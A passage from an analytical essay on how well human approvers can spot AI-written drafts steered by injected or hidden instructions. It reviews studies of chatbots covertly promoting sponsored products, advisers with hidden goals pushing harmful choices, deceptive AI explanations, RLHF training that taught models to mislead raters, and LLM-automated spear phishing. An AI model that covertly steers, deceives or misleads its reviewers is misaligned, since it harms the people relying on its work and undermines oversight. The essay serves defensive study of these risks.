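After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked, from a list of every book the system had shown them, the ones they thought it had favored. The detection score is the share of those picks that were sponsored, and participants who said no scored zero.

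This score is the share of a participant's picks that were correct, not the share of people who caught the promotion. A participant who picked two books and was right about one scored 50%. Someone who saw four sponsored books and picked only one of them scored 100%, because the score doesn't count missed books.

The low scores come mostly from shoppers who noticed no bias. When the chatbot persuaded openly, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but those who did were right about roughly 80% of the books they picked out as sponsored, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% noticed bias, and 68% of their picks were right.

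HAT-Lab's participants had much more trouble going from noticing an attack to identifying it, but they had to explain in their own words how the attack worked, which is harder than picking a book from a list. Picking the right book also shows only that a person knows what the chatbot favored, not that they know someone had instructed it to.

About 10.7% of the neutral chatbot's users reported bias, although it had no instructions to persuade them, which gives a rough false-alarm rate. The rate is only rough because the chatbot still listed sponsored books first, though most of the books these users picked were not sponsored. With this rate, sensitivity (d') is about 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.2 for hidden persuasion. The difference in reported bias between the hidden-persuasion and neutral groups is small enough to be due to chance.

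Detection at a d' of 0.2 is close to useless in an office. If the purchasing officer did as well as these shoppers on 1,000 drafts, 5 of them steered with hidden intent, the officer would flag about 106 clean drafts and, on average, fewer than one of the steered ones.

However, the question about bias may have made people look less observant than they were. In the labeled group, 60% of participants said they had noticed no bias, even though they had read a warning and seen a label on every promoted book. Some of them surely knew that the chatbot was promoting books but didn't think of open promotion as "bias". Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to their judgment of the chatbot. People in the other groups may also have recognized a sales pitch but answered no. More people would probably have said yes if asked whether the assistant had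 pushed any particular book.

### What it costs to hide the persuasion

Telling the chatbot to hide its intent cut the detection score by almost half, from 17.9% to 9.5%. It also cut the share of people who chose a sponsored book by a third, from 61.2% to 40.7%. About 20% would have chosen a sponsored book without any persuasion, so the effect of the persuasion fell by half, from 41 percentage points to 21.

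Concealment can reduce influence by far more than that, as in an experiment where eight weeks of covert political persuasion barely changed people's views. The total variation limit implies that concealment will reduce influence at least somewhat, since only a difference in the text can change what people choose.

Salvi and colleagues had three language models label the tactics in each of the chatbots' descriptions, and counted a label only if all three agreed. When persuading openly, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. They tied sponsored books to the shopper's stated tastes 65 points more often. They gave the other books caveats and warnings 55 points more often than sponsored books, and perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Claims that the catalog showed to be false were rare, and only 3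 points more frequent for sponsored books.

The chatbots' descriptions of the alternatives seem to have mattered most. Caveats and flat descriptions for the other books predicted a sponsored choice better than any kind of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots adapted their tactics to each conversation, and some shoppers may have prompted these tactics and also been more likely to choose a sponsored book anyway. Human coders also agreed least on what counted as a "flat description". But if the result holds, the purchasing officer could learn more from how the memo describes suppliers B and C than from checking its claims about A. That still wouldn't show whether the memo had been manipulated, because an honest memo would also contain more detail about the best offer and more criticism of the rest.

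When told to hide their intent, the chatbots mostly gave up the tactics a reader could easily spot. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the gap in personal appeals from 65 to 33. The gap in caveats about the alternatives shrank less, from 55 to 38. Descriptions of sponsored books had been 67 words longer than the others and were still 29 words longer, even though the instructions also said to keep the descriptions similar in length. In the researchers' statistical model, differences in tactics and wording account for nearly all of the lost persuasion, although the margin of error is wide.

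Whether hiding is worthwhile depends on what happens to an attacker who gets caught. If shoppers had noticed bias equally often whichever book they chose, and everyone who noticed had backed out, open persuasion would still have placed about 48 sponsored books per 100 shoppers, compared with 35 for hidden persuasion. A supplier who risks only the one sale would therefore do better to persuade openly, while one who could lose all future business with the company has a much stronger reason to hide.

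How well a chatbot steers shoppers while hiding its intent may also depend on the model. In the hidden-intent group, the share choosing a sponsored book ranged from 29% with DeepSeek v3.2 to 51% with Gemini 3 Pro. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but the range is wide enough to be worth testing with more people.

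### Labels, and what people did once they knew

The label and warning together lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels like those common in online shopping are far from sufficient. This seems right, but the 95% confidence interval is from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1, so the label may have helped somewhat.

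The result also doesn't show whether people who noticed the promotion acted on that knowledge. The label raised the share of people who noticed by about 18 points. If all of those extra people had avoided sponsored books, sponsored choices should have fallen by about 11 points, which is within the interval. In some conversations, the chatbot turned the label into a selling point by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

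This comparison and the one about hidden intent share a weakness. The researchers tested the search page, the neutral chatbot and the openly persuading chatbot in January 2026, and the other two groups in February. They recruited everyone in the same way, so the timing probably made little difference, but they did not randomly assign who saw a label.

The experiment also came close to measuring what participants would actually do, by letting them keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the openly persuading group, the share keeping their book fell by 5.2 percentage points. About 152 people in that group had initially kept their book, and 26 of them, or about one in six, switched to the dollar, while 5 people switched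 the other way. The fall was almost the same (5.0 points) in the labeled group, whose members had supposedly known about the promotion from the start.

Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots had genuinely convinced the shoppers. A simpler explanation is that the steered shoppers had little to regret. All the books came from lists of favorites, and the software picked the sponsored ones at random, so a sponsored book was about as good as any other. The purchasing officer would have much more reason to reverse the decision, since a supplier with the best offer has less need to plant instructions.

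### Why a shopper is not quite an approver

These shoppers were choosing something for themselves, and nobody had asked them to review the chatbot's work. The instructions prohibited looking up the books elsewhere, which ruled out the most obvious way of checking. The stakes were also low. About two-thirds preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, and in a pilot with a $2 alternative, almost everyone took the cash. An approver responsible for a contract would presumably read more critically, so the shoppers' noticing rates could underestimate how often an approver would notice.

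However, the shoppers saw all five descriptions side by side, one full of praise and the rest lukewarm. Many agents' drafts don't allow such an easy comparison.

Unlike an injection, the steering also came from the chatbot's operator, who set the goal in a long system prompt, which models generally treat as authoritative. For the two groups with undisclosed persuasion, the operator also wrote in the prompt that users had consented to being deceived. A hidden sentence in a supplier's email lacks that authority, and the agent may ignore it. The 61.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an injection would succeed. The noticing rates should apply better to injections, because they depend on the text the model writes once it follows the instruction, wherever the instruction came from.

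### Brands that people saw but didn't take for ads

A smaller experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), had 179 people use a chatbot for a wider range of tasks, such as planning meals, writing a story and drafting a cover letter. The researchers told participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. For about two-thirds of them, the chatbot worked a product into its answers whenever one was remotely relevant, choosing it to fit the topic and what it had inferred about the user. Half of this group also saw a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each reply that contained an ad.

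*GenAI Advertising*, a 2024 preprint of the study, reports that between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer took them for ads. One participant "felt like it was just giving suggestions". Another had noticed Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed that the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. These people had seen the manipulated text and thought it was an ordinary part of a good answer. If they had been asked whether they noticed "anything unusual", they would have been counted as noticing nothing.

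Of just under 60 people whose replies carried the link, 29 didn't notice it and only about four clicked on it. Tang and Shin (2026) later wrote in an article for general readers, *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, that half of the participants didn't notice advertising language. That goes a little further than the preprint, which asked about the link, because people can miss a link in the corner and still recognize the ad. The ad's position within the reply might matter too. *LLMAdBench* (2026) notes that earlier studies hadn't isolated the effect of position. It compares positions and examines how disclosing the sponsorship changes their effect.

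Tang and Shin advise readers to be suspicious of unfamiliar brands and sudden changes in tone. This advice could help someone who asked for a diet plan and got an unknown calorie-counting app. It wouldn't help the purchasing officer much, because every supplier in the memo has a good reason to be there.

Users can also ask the chatbot itself. Roughly 18 people in the labeled groups asked it about the ads, but one participant complained that it had denied being paid to advertise. Microsoft advises users to ask an assistant why it recommends something and to request references. An honest explanation might expose a weak recommendation, but whatever steered the recommendation may also steer the explanation. References can also mislead, since some of Tang, Sun and colleagues' participants took the advertising links for credible sources.

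Changing the request before the assistant answers may work better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested four short prompts that a user could add when an operator had nudged a model towards sponsored products. The strongest cut sponsored recommendations by an average factor of 47 in ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. This protects users who never notice the steering. However, the test involved no human readers, and a tidy format wouldn't correct a false price inserted by an injection.

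The cover letters are the case most like an approver's. The chatbot wrote an ad for the design tool Canva into one participant's letter, as a first-person claim about using it to make classroom materials. The participant reported this as inappropriate. Another had to ask repeatedly for product links to be removed, and the final letter still mentioned a website. Across the advertising groups, 34 people found the ads a nuisance in writing tasks. People seem to object more readily when a draft is written in their name and mentions something that doesn't belong there. A supplier's name in a purchasing memo doesn't stand out in that way.

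## Readers judging deceptive text and advisers with hidden aims

When nothing in a draft looks out of place, the approver has to decide whether to believe it. Psychologists have studied that kind of decision for decades, mostly by having people listen to someone who may be lying. Those listeners did only slightly better than chance, but unlike the purchasing officer, they couldn't look anything up.

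### Lies told aloud

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies of 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies. Treated as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, these figures give a sensitivity (d') of about 0.2, as low as that of the shoppers whose chatbot had instructions to hide its persuasion.

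The 54% applies to an even mix of lies and truths. For any other mix, the accuracy of the same judges would be

accuracy = 61% × (share of true statements) + 47% × (share of lies)

If only 5 in 1,000 statements were lies, these judges would be right 61% of the time but would catch no larger share of the lies. Someone who believed every statement would be right 99.5% of the time.

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014) proposes that people miss lies because they believe what others tell them, without considering whether it is true, until something triggers suspicion. The trigger may be an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from a third party. This default works well in ordinary life because most people are honest most of the time, but it works badly in a laboratory, where half the statements may be lies and listeners have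 little to go on except the speaker's manner, which is a poor guide. When Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked 202 students how they had discovered a lie, most described physical evidence, a confession or information from someone else, and the discovery often came days or weeks after the lie.

Critics doubt that any such default exists. Street (2015), in *ALIED*, argues that people make an informed guess. When a statement gives them little to go on, they rely on what they know about the situation, and they usually guess "honest" because speakers usually are. If they have reason to expect lies, they guess "lying". This is hard to settle by experiment, because asking people whether a speaker is lying raises the suspicion that Levine says is normally absent.

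Both theories predict that the purchasing officer will accept the memo on an ordinary day. If Levine is right, the officer needs a trigger to become suspicious, preferably something in this particular memo, whereas if Street is right, news that attacks have become common would be enough. But that news would make the officer more suspicious of clean memos too, so it would mainly change their criterion for suspecting a memo.

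### When the statement is a document

Readers of a memo probably lose little by not seeing or hearing its writer. Bond and DePaulo found that people were worse at judging lies when they could only see the speaker than when they could hear the speaker, so watching someone's face and gestures doesn't help much.

A human liar has to remember the truth while inventing something else, and may get nervous or keep the story short. There is no reason to expect any of this from a model that follows an injected instruction. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, the descriptions of promoted books were longer than those of other books. A slanted memo may also contain no lie for a reviewer to detect.

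The officer's big advantage is access to the supplier quotes. The students' accounts suggest that people catch lies with evidence, and an approver can often open that evidence easily. Someone who checks it could therefore do better than 54%. That figure is a more reasonable guess for someone who only reads the memo and asks whether it sounds right. But if Levine is correct, a fluent memo from a reliable agent gives the officer no reason to start checking.

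### Learning to recognize machine writing

People can get better at telling AI text from human text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. Each pair contained the real continuation of a human-written text and GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Participants who got no feedback picked the human passage 55.4% of the time. Those who learned the answer after each pair got 65.1% right and improved as they went along.

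Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. At the top of the seven-point confidence scale, they were right less than half the time. They seem to have relied on fixed ideas about AI prose, such as that it is stiff and formal, and they tended to assume the more readable passage was written by a human. Feedback corrected much of this.

Recognizing the style of AI writing doesn't help the purchasing officer tell a steered memo from a clean one, because the same model writes both and its habits of style will appear in both. Sentences dictated word for word by an attacker could clash with the rest of the draft, but an attacker can influence a memo without dictating any.

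The training method is more promising than the skill it taught, because people dropped bad strategies once they saw them fail. In most offices, nobody tells the officer when a memo was manipulated, so a bad strategy for spotting manipulation can last for years. The officer would need feedback on manipulated drafts specifically, since practice on anything else could make them more confident without improving detection.

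Readers don't seem to become more resistant to a text when they know a machine wrote it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. The messages moved people's views on policies by almost 10 percentage points, whether the label credited an AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the label.

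People may even be less critical in conversation when they know they're talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something whose position they consider fixed. The effect may not carry over to an approver reading a finished memo, who isn't in a debate. But mentally arguing with a memo is one of the few ways to test it without opening the sources, and approvers may do less of that too when they know an AI wrote it.

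### Advisers that promote the wrong option

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people advisers running on GPT-4o, some with hidden instructions to steer participants towards a bad choice. Each participant worked through three scenarios, either about purchases (such as a fitness tracker) or about emotional problems (such as a conflict with a friend). Each scenario included a user's request and four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the adviser for at least ten turns.

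A neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user. A manipulative one had a scoring system that gave it 100 points if the user ended up favoring one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good option. A third adviser had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% or 35.8% | 61.4% or 62.3% | 59.6% |
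| Switched to the good option, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Mentioned a hidden motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned a hidden motive, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

Two cells have two figures each because the abstract and the results section disagree. Whichever figures are used, the hidden goal raised the share of harmful switches on purchases by at least 26 percentage points.

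The purchase scenarios match the supplier memo well because participants had something to check the advice against. The request stated the user's requirements and budget. One harmful product was over budget, another was cheap at first but had subscription fees that eventually exceeded the budget, and a third resembled a scam, with few or no reviews and only advance orders available. Participants had also recorded their own ratings before the conversation, but despite all this, most moved to a bad option.

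However, the needs and the money belonged to an imaginary user, so a wrong choice had no consequences for participants. The manipulative advisers also had ten or more turns to answer objections, while a memo offers only one chance to persuade. Even with the neutral adviser, people moved to a harmful option in at least 28% of cases, so some scenarios were probably confusing to begin with.

Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants about suspicion. The figures in the table come from open comments at the end, so they include only people who chose to mention it. For purchases, the percentages correspond to 0 of 40 people with the neutral adviser, 5 of 38 with the hidden goal and 11 of 38 with the added tactics. The lack of false alarms suggests that those who complained had really noticed something. But 60 of the 76 people with a manipulative adviser did not mention it, and most rated the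 adviser as helpful. More would probably have said yes to a direct question like HAT-Lab's, but some people in the neutral group might have said yes too.

The list of tactics did not make the adviser more effective at changing choices. It may have made people more suspicious, although the difference between 5 and 11 people could be due to chance. An attacker therefore has little reason to inject more than a sentence stating the goal. The model can supply the arguments, which may be less conspicuous than standard manipulation tactics, and a reviewer trained to look for urgency or guilt trips could easily miss them.

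*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) addresses some of these weaknesses with experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants' decisions have real stakes, and the researchers separately measure how often a model uses manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs and behavior change. This helps approvers because the cues people can most easily be taught to spot may not be the ones that change decisions.

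### False explanations

Unlike a bare recommendation, a memo gives reasons, and reasons can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people each judge 20 news headlines or trivia statements. Participants rated how true a statement was from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3.

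A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. An explanation added another 0.32 and 0.72 points to these effects. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one when it came with a deceptive explanation.

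The title's claim that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones has weaker support. Danry and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first rating. Someone who already thinks a true headline is true can't move much further when an honest explanation agrees, so honest explanations may have had less room to change ratings. The comparison was also not part of the registered plan. The researchers also mislabel one of their example trivia items. They count "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The main results are about headlines, so this error doesn't affect them directly.

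One more hopeful finding is that people judging false headlines were less convinced by explanations that did not logically support the verdict, so it is worth checking whether a draft's reasons lead to its conclusion. A reviewer who does this would catch a memo that praises supplier A's reliability and then recommends A on price, but not one that consistently gives reliability too much weight.

Like Danry and colleagues, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured trust rather than suspicion in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. Participants rated the models that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than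 those that debunked it, and reported more trust in AI after talking to them. A reviewer's good opinion of a draft is therefore poor evidence that the draft is honest.

Telling the model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Neither safeguard would help much with the supplier memo, because recommending a supplier is an ordinary request and the model can slant the memo using only true statements.

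### Text trained to win approval

Even without an attacker, a model's training might make a draft more convincing than it should be. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs and the training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. If raters miss some errors, the training may favor those errors.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 35 people judge answers about long passages and 10 students judge computer programs. The first group had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

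| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | All judgments that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific ratings | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely got better at the tasks themselves. In the first row, people did worse than chance. After training, the models backed wrong answers with invented statistics or selected quotations and argued more consistently. Before training, a model might start by defending answer A and end by defending B, which is easy to spot. The trained models' programs were harder to read but still passed the simple tests people tended to write. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and still made more mistakes.

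But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially prone to exploiting flaws in the ratings, and may account for a large part of the findings. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

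The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models deceptive. It is better evidence about readers, because the bugs concern how the models came to write as they did, and people really did approve the resulting text. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (just under 4,000 words), which few people can read in three minutes. The reviewers had the source and were paid to be right, but like the purchasing officer with four long quotes to read before a meeting, they didn't have time to check properly.

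Later work has concentrated on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which biases in people's preferences pass into the reward and then into the model's behavior. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a clear case in a released product, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Memos from such a model would sound agreeable even without injected instructions, so an agreeable tone is not a sign of an attack.

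### Eight weeks of covert argument

A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, provides the best evidence that hidden persuasion is often weak. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

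Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

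This is strong evidence on the question they asked, because the experiment was large, randomized, registered in advance and far longer than most persuasion studies. Its result also fits a wider puzzle. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI arguing openly changed more minds than championship debaters did and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. Yet Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this ability has not carried over to real-world persuasion, even though every political campaign has access to it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise expects real-world influence to be harder than laboratory results suggest.

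The abstract of Velez and colleagues' paper gives no figure for how many participants noticed the covert arguments. The small effect doesn't show how many did, because participants may have noticed the arguments and dismissed them, missed them and remained unmoved, or rarely encountered them.

Exposure to the covert arguments probably matters a lot. The chatbot could make its case only after the user raised a topic related to the policy, and many people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If only a fifth of participants did (an invented figure), an average shift of 1 point would mean a shift of 5 points among those who saw the arguments. A covert argument also has to be short enough to fit into an answer about something else. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage to how much information it can supply quickly, and coached human experts could match an AI that was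 limited to human speed and length.

Content steering doesn't have this exposure problem. The officer asks for a comparison of suppliers, and the supplier's email is part of the material, so every reader of the memo sees the slanted argument when deciding. The officer also probably has no firm view of the suppliers yet, whereas Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against views people already held. Undisclosed promotion of books and hidden goals in Sabour and colleagues' purchase scenarios both had large effects under similar conditions, so hiding the aim doesn't by itself make persuasion weak.

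### When one approval commits the money

The field experiment offers some reassurance about slow influence. If an agent occasionally praises supplier A in unrelated answers, the officer's general opinion of A probably won't change much in two months. This is less certain for people who write about a topic with a slanted assistant, since their opinions changed in a single session.

But a steered memo can succeed without a lasting change in anyone's opinion. A political campaign needs many people to change their minds and still hold the new view on election day, while the supplier only needs one officer not to object to the memo. The officer may have no feelings about supplier A and approve the memo because it looks like competent work.

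A small effect can also be expensive when the decision is large. Suppose that choosing supplier A by mistake would cost the company $50,000. An injection that raises A's chance of winning from 20% to 30% has an expected cost of $5,000 per memo, and a one-point increase costs $500. The supplier can write the hidden paragraph for almost nothing and send the same text to every company that asks for a quote.

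Mistaken beliefs are also easier to undo than purchases. Costello and colleagues reversed the effect of their conspiracy-promoting chatbots by correcting the chatbots' claims. If the officer learns about the hidden paragraph a month after signing, a correction will restore their opinion of the other suppliers, but the contract may still bind the company.

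## What phishing studies show about reading for hostile intent

Phishing can also succeed through a single careless decision. A phishing email poses as an ordinary message so that its reader will click a link, open a file or type in a password. Like the purchasing officer, the reader is busy with routine work and sees text that an attacker has shaped. Researchers have measured how often people fall for phishing in real inboxes and in laboratories, and the two kinds of study are useful for different questions.

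### Clicks in the inbox and judgments in the laboratory

In a field experiment, researchers send harmless imitations of phishing emails to employees during an ordinary working week and count who clicks. Most recipients aren't on guard, which makes the setting realistic. But the click rate doesn't show why the others didn't click. They may have recognized the attack, had no interest in the offer or been on vacation. The click rate also doesn't show how many genuine emails the same people distrusted, so researchers can't calculate a false-alarm rate or sensitivity (d') from it.

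Phishing studies also make people look more careful than they would be as approvers. Inattention often protects people from phishing, because an ignored email does no harm, but an inattentive approver usually sends the draft.

In laboratory sorting tasks, people know what they are looking for. The test used in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* tells people that some of its 40 emails are phishing and has them rate how suspicious each one is. Because the rest are safe, the researchers can calculate d'. But such tasks may overstate how well people do in real life. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* gives three reasons its own task may have done so: half the emails were phishing, participants knew the aim of the research, and they had no time limit. Knowing the aim does seem to help. *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research, describes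 a 117-person experiment in which participants who knew it was about phishing did better than those who didn't.

People can be bad at detecting phishing even when they are on guard. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) reports three sorting experiments in which participants performed close to chance. They were overconfident and didn't find the task especially difficult.

An approver's situation falls between the two settings. Like laboratory participants, approvers must decide on every item they see, but nobody has told them that some drafts are attacks.

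### Personalized phishing at a German university

The best recent field evidence is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which Czybik, Kouam and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. They targeted 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig to test whether language models could automate spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors each email to its recipient.

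The attack started with only an email address. Software searched the web for the address and downloaded the first five results. Small language models then extracted information about the person from those pages, turned it into a profile, picked a plausible sender from a list of 12, and wrote the email. The emails were typically conference invitations or requests to collaborate. Producing 4,010 of them cost about $120, or $0.03 each.

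Other employees got a generic email, either a password notice adapted from the university's earlier phishing exercises or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. A senior researcher also wrote personalized emails to 100 people, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing each email.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
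| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The published rate for the emails personalized by models is 10.0% because in that row the researchers divided by the number of emails sent rather than the number delivered.

Summaries describe the increase as either 2.4 times or nearly triple. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, uses both. The figure depends on the comparison. The published 10.0% is 2.4 times the rate for the generic email written by a person and 2.7 times the rate for the generic email written by a model. The paper also reports 2.74, which matches the rate for all personalized emails, including the researcher's, divided by the rate for all generic ones.

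None of these ratios isolates the effect of personalization, because the groups contained different kinds of people. Employees with no information about them online could receive only generic emails, and they clicked on 3.6% of those. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have information about them online. Recipients clicked on 32 of the 547 emails that arrived, or 5.9%. Personalization by models raised the click rate to about 1.8 times that level (95% confidence interval roughly 1.25 to 2.5), so "nearly double" is a fairer summary than "nearly triple".

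The increase came almost entirely from people with a small or moderate amount of information online, who clicked on 12.4% of the personalized emails and 6.0% of the generic ones. For people with the most information, the rates were 6.3% and 5.5%. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased more when they had a lot of material, so fewer specific details about the person reached the email. An attacker who injects an instruction into a supplier's quote wouldn't need to research the purchasing officer. The officer's agent already has the request and all the quotes, so it can fit the argument to the officer's needs.

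A week before the first emails, the university told the employees that a phishing exercise was coming, linked to training materials, and asked them to delete anything suspicious. Without that notice, more of them would probably have clicked.

### Volunteers who expected marketing emails

*Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher click rates in a smaller experiment. Its 101 participants, mostly recruited around universities, had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and given their affiliation and field of work. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. The click rate was 12% for a generic email adapted from spam, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from automated web research, and 56% when people could correct the model's work.

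These volunteers had asked for emails of roughly this kind and had told the researchers what they worked on, so their higher rates don't mean that they were five times as gullible as the employees in Braunschweig.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54% click rate for the model's emails is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 71%. The results show that personalized emails did better than spam, but not that the model was as good as the experts. An accident also raised the experts' click rate. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link expanded in a way nobody had intended, and 72% of those recipients clicked, compared with about 38% of the other 13. In Braunschweig, the human writer did more than twice as well as the models, but those were small models running on the researchers' own hardware. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models can probably write better phishing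 emails than those used in either experiment.

The participants' explanations are more useful for judging an approver's position. People most often named the sender when Heiding and colleagues asked what had seemed suspicious. About 40% of those who received the model's emails said personalization made them trust the message more, compared with about 20% of those who received the experts' email and none of those who received the spam.

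The researchers also tested language models as detectors. According to the abstract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives, but the 97.25% is the share of the 363 phishing emails that it caught (353). Only 18 emails were genuine, so a true false-alarm rate as high as about 15% could still have produced no false alarms. That rate would be unworkable in an office where attacks are rare. About 300 of the phishing emails also came from the same prompt template, which may have made them easier to recognize.

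GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails that participants had received, while Claude flagged all of them. Both models are now old, so neither result is a good guide to what current ones can do. The models could also see the sender's address, and Claude frequently gave the sender as a reason for its suspicion. Even a newer model would lose that clue when screening drafts from the company's own agent, just as a person does.

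### Why people miss more attacks when attacks are rare

Almost every email in an ordinary inbox is genuine, and this seems to make the few attacks harder to catch. People miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, used simulated office work to test whether people miss more email attacks when attacks are rare. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1%, 5% or 20%) were attacks. Participants first practiced on 20 emails, half of them attacks, and had to identify at least 80% of the attacks to continue, so they could recognize many such attacks when they expected them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate. On such a curve, each halving of the attack rate lowers accuracy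 by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 2% to 1% lowers it about as much as going from 20% to 10%.

The sample was only 33 students, according to the security company Kaspersky. If the groups were equal in size, the 1% group faced only about 33 attacks in total, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. But two other experiments support the general result. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer describes an earlier monitoring experiment in which people also detected fewer signals when signals were rare. Sarno and Neider's second experiment found that a low share of phishing emails can reduce sensitivity.

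Whether sensitivity or the criterion changes matters a great deal. A reader can miss more rare attacks without reading any less well. Suppose a reader wants to make as few errors as possible and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Under the standard model, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − base rate) / base rate] / d'

For a reader with a d' of 1.5, this gives a hit rate of 77% when half the drafts are steered, 43% when 20% are, 11% when 5% are, and 1% when 1% are. The hit rate falls because the reader has learned that calling a draft clean is nearly always correct when steered drafts are rare. A reader who considered a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm would catch 77% of steered drafts even when only 1% are steered, but would also flag 23% of the clean ones.

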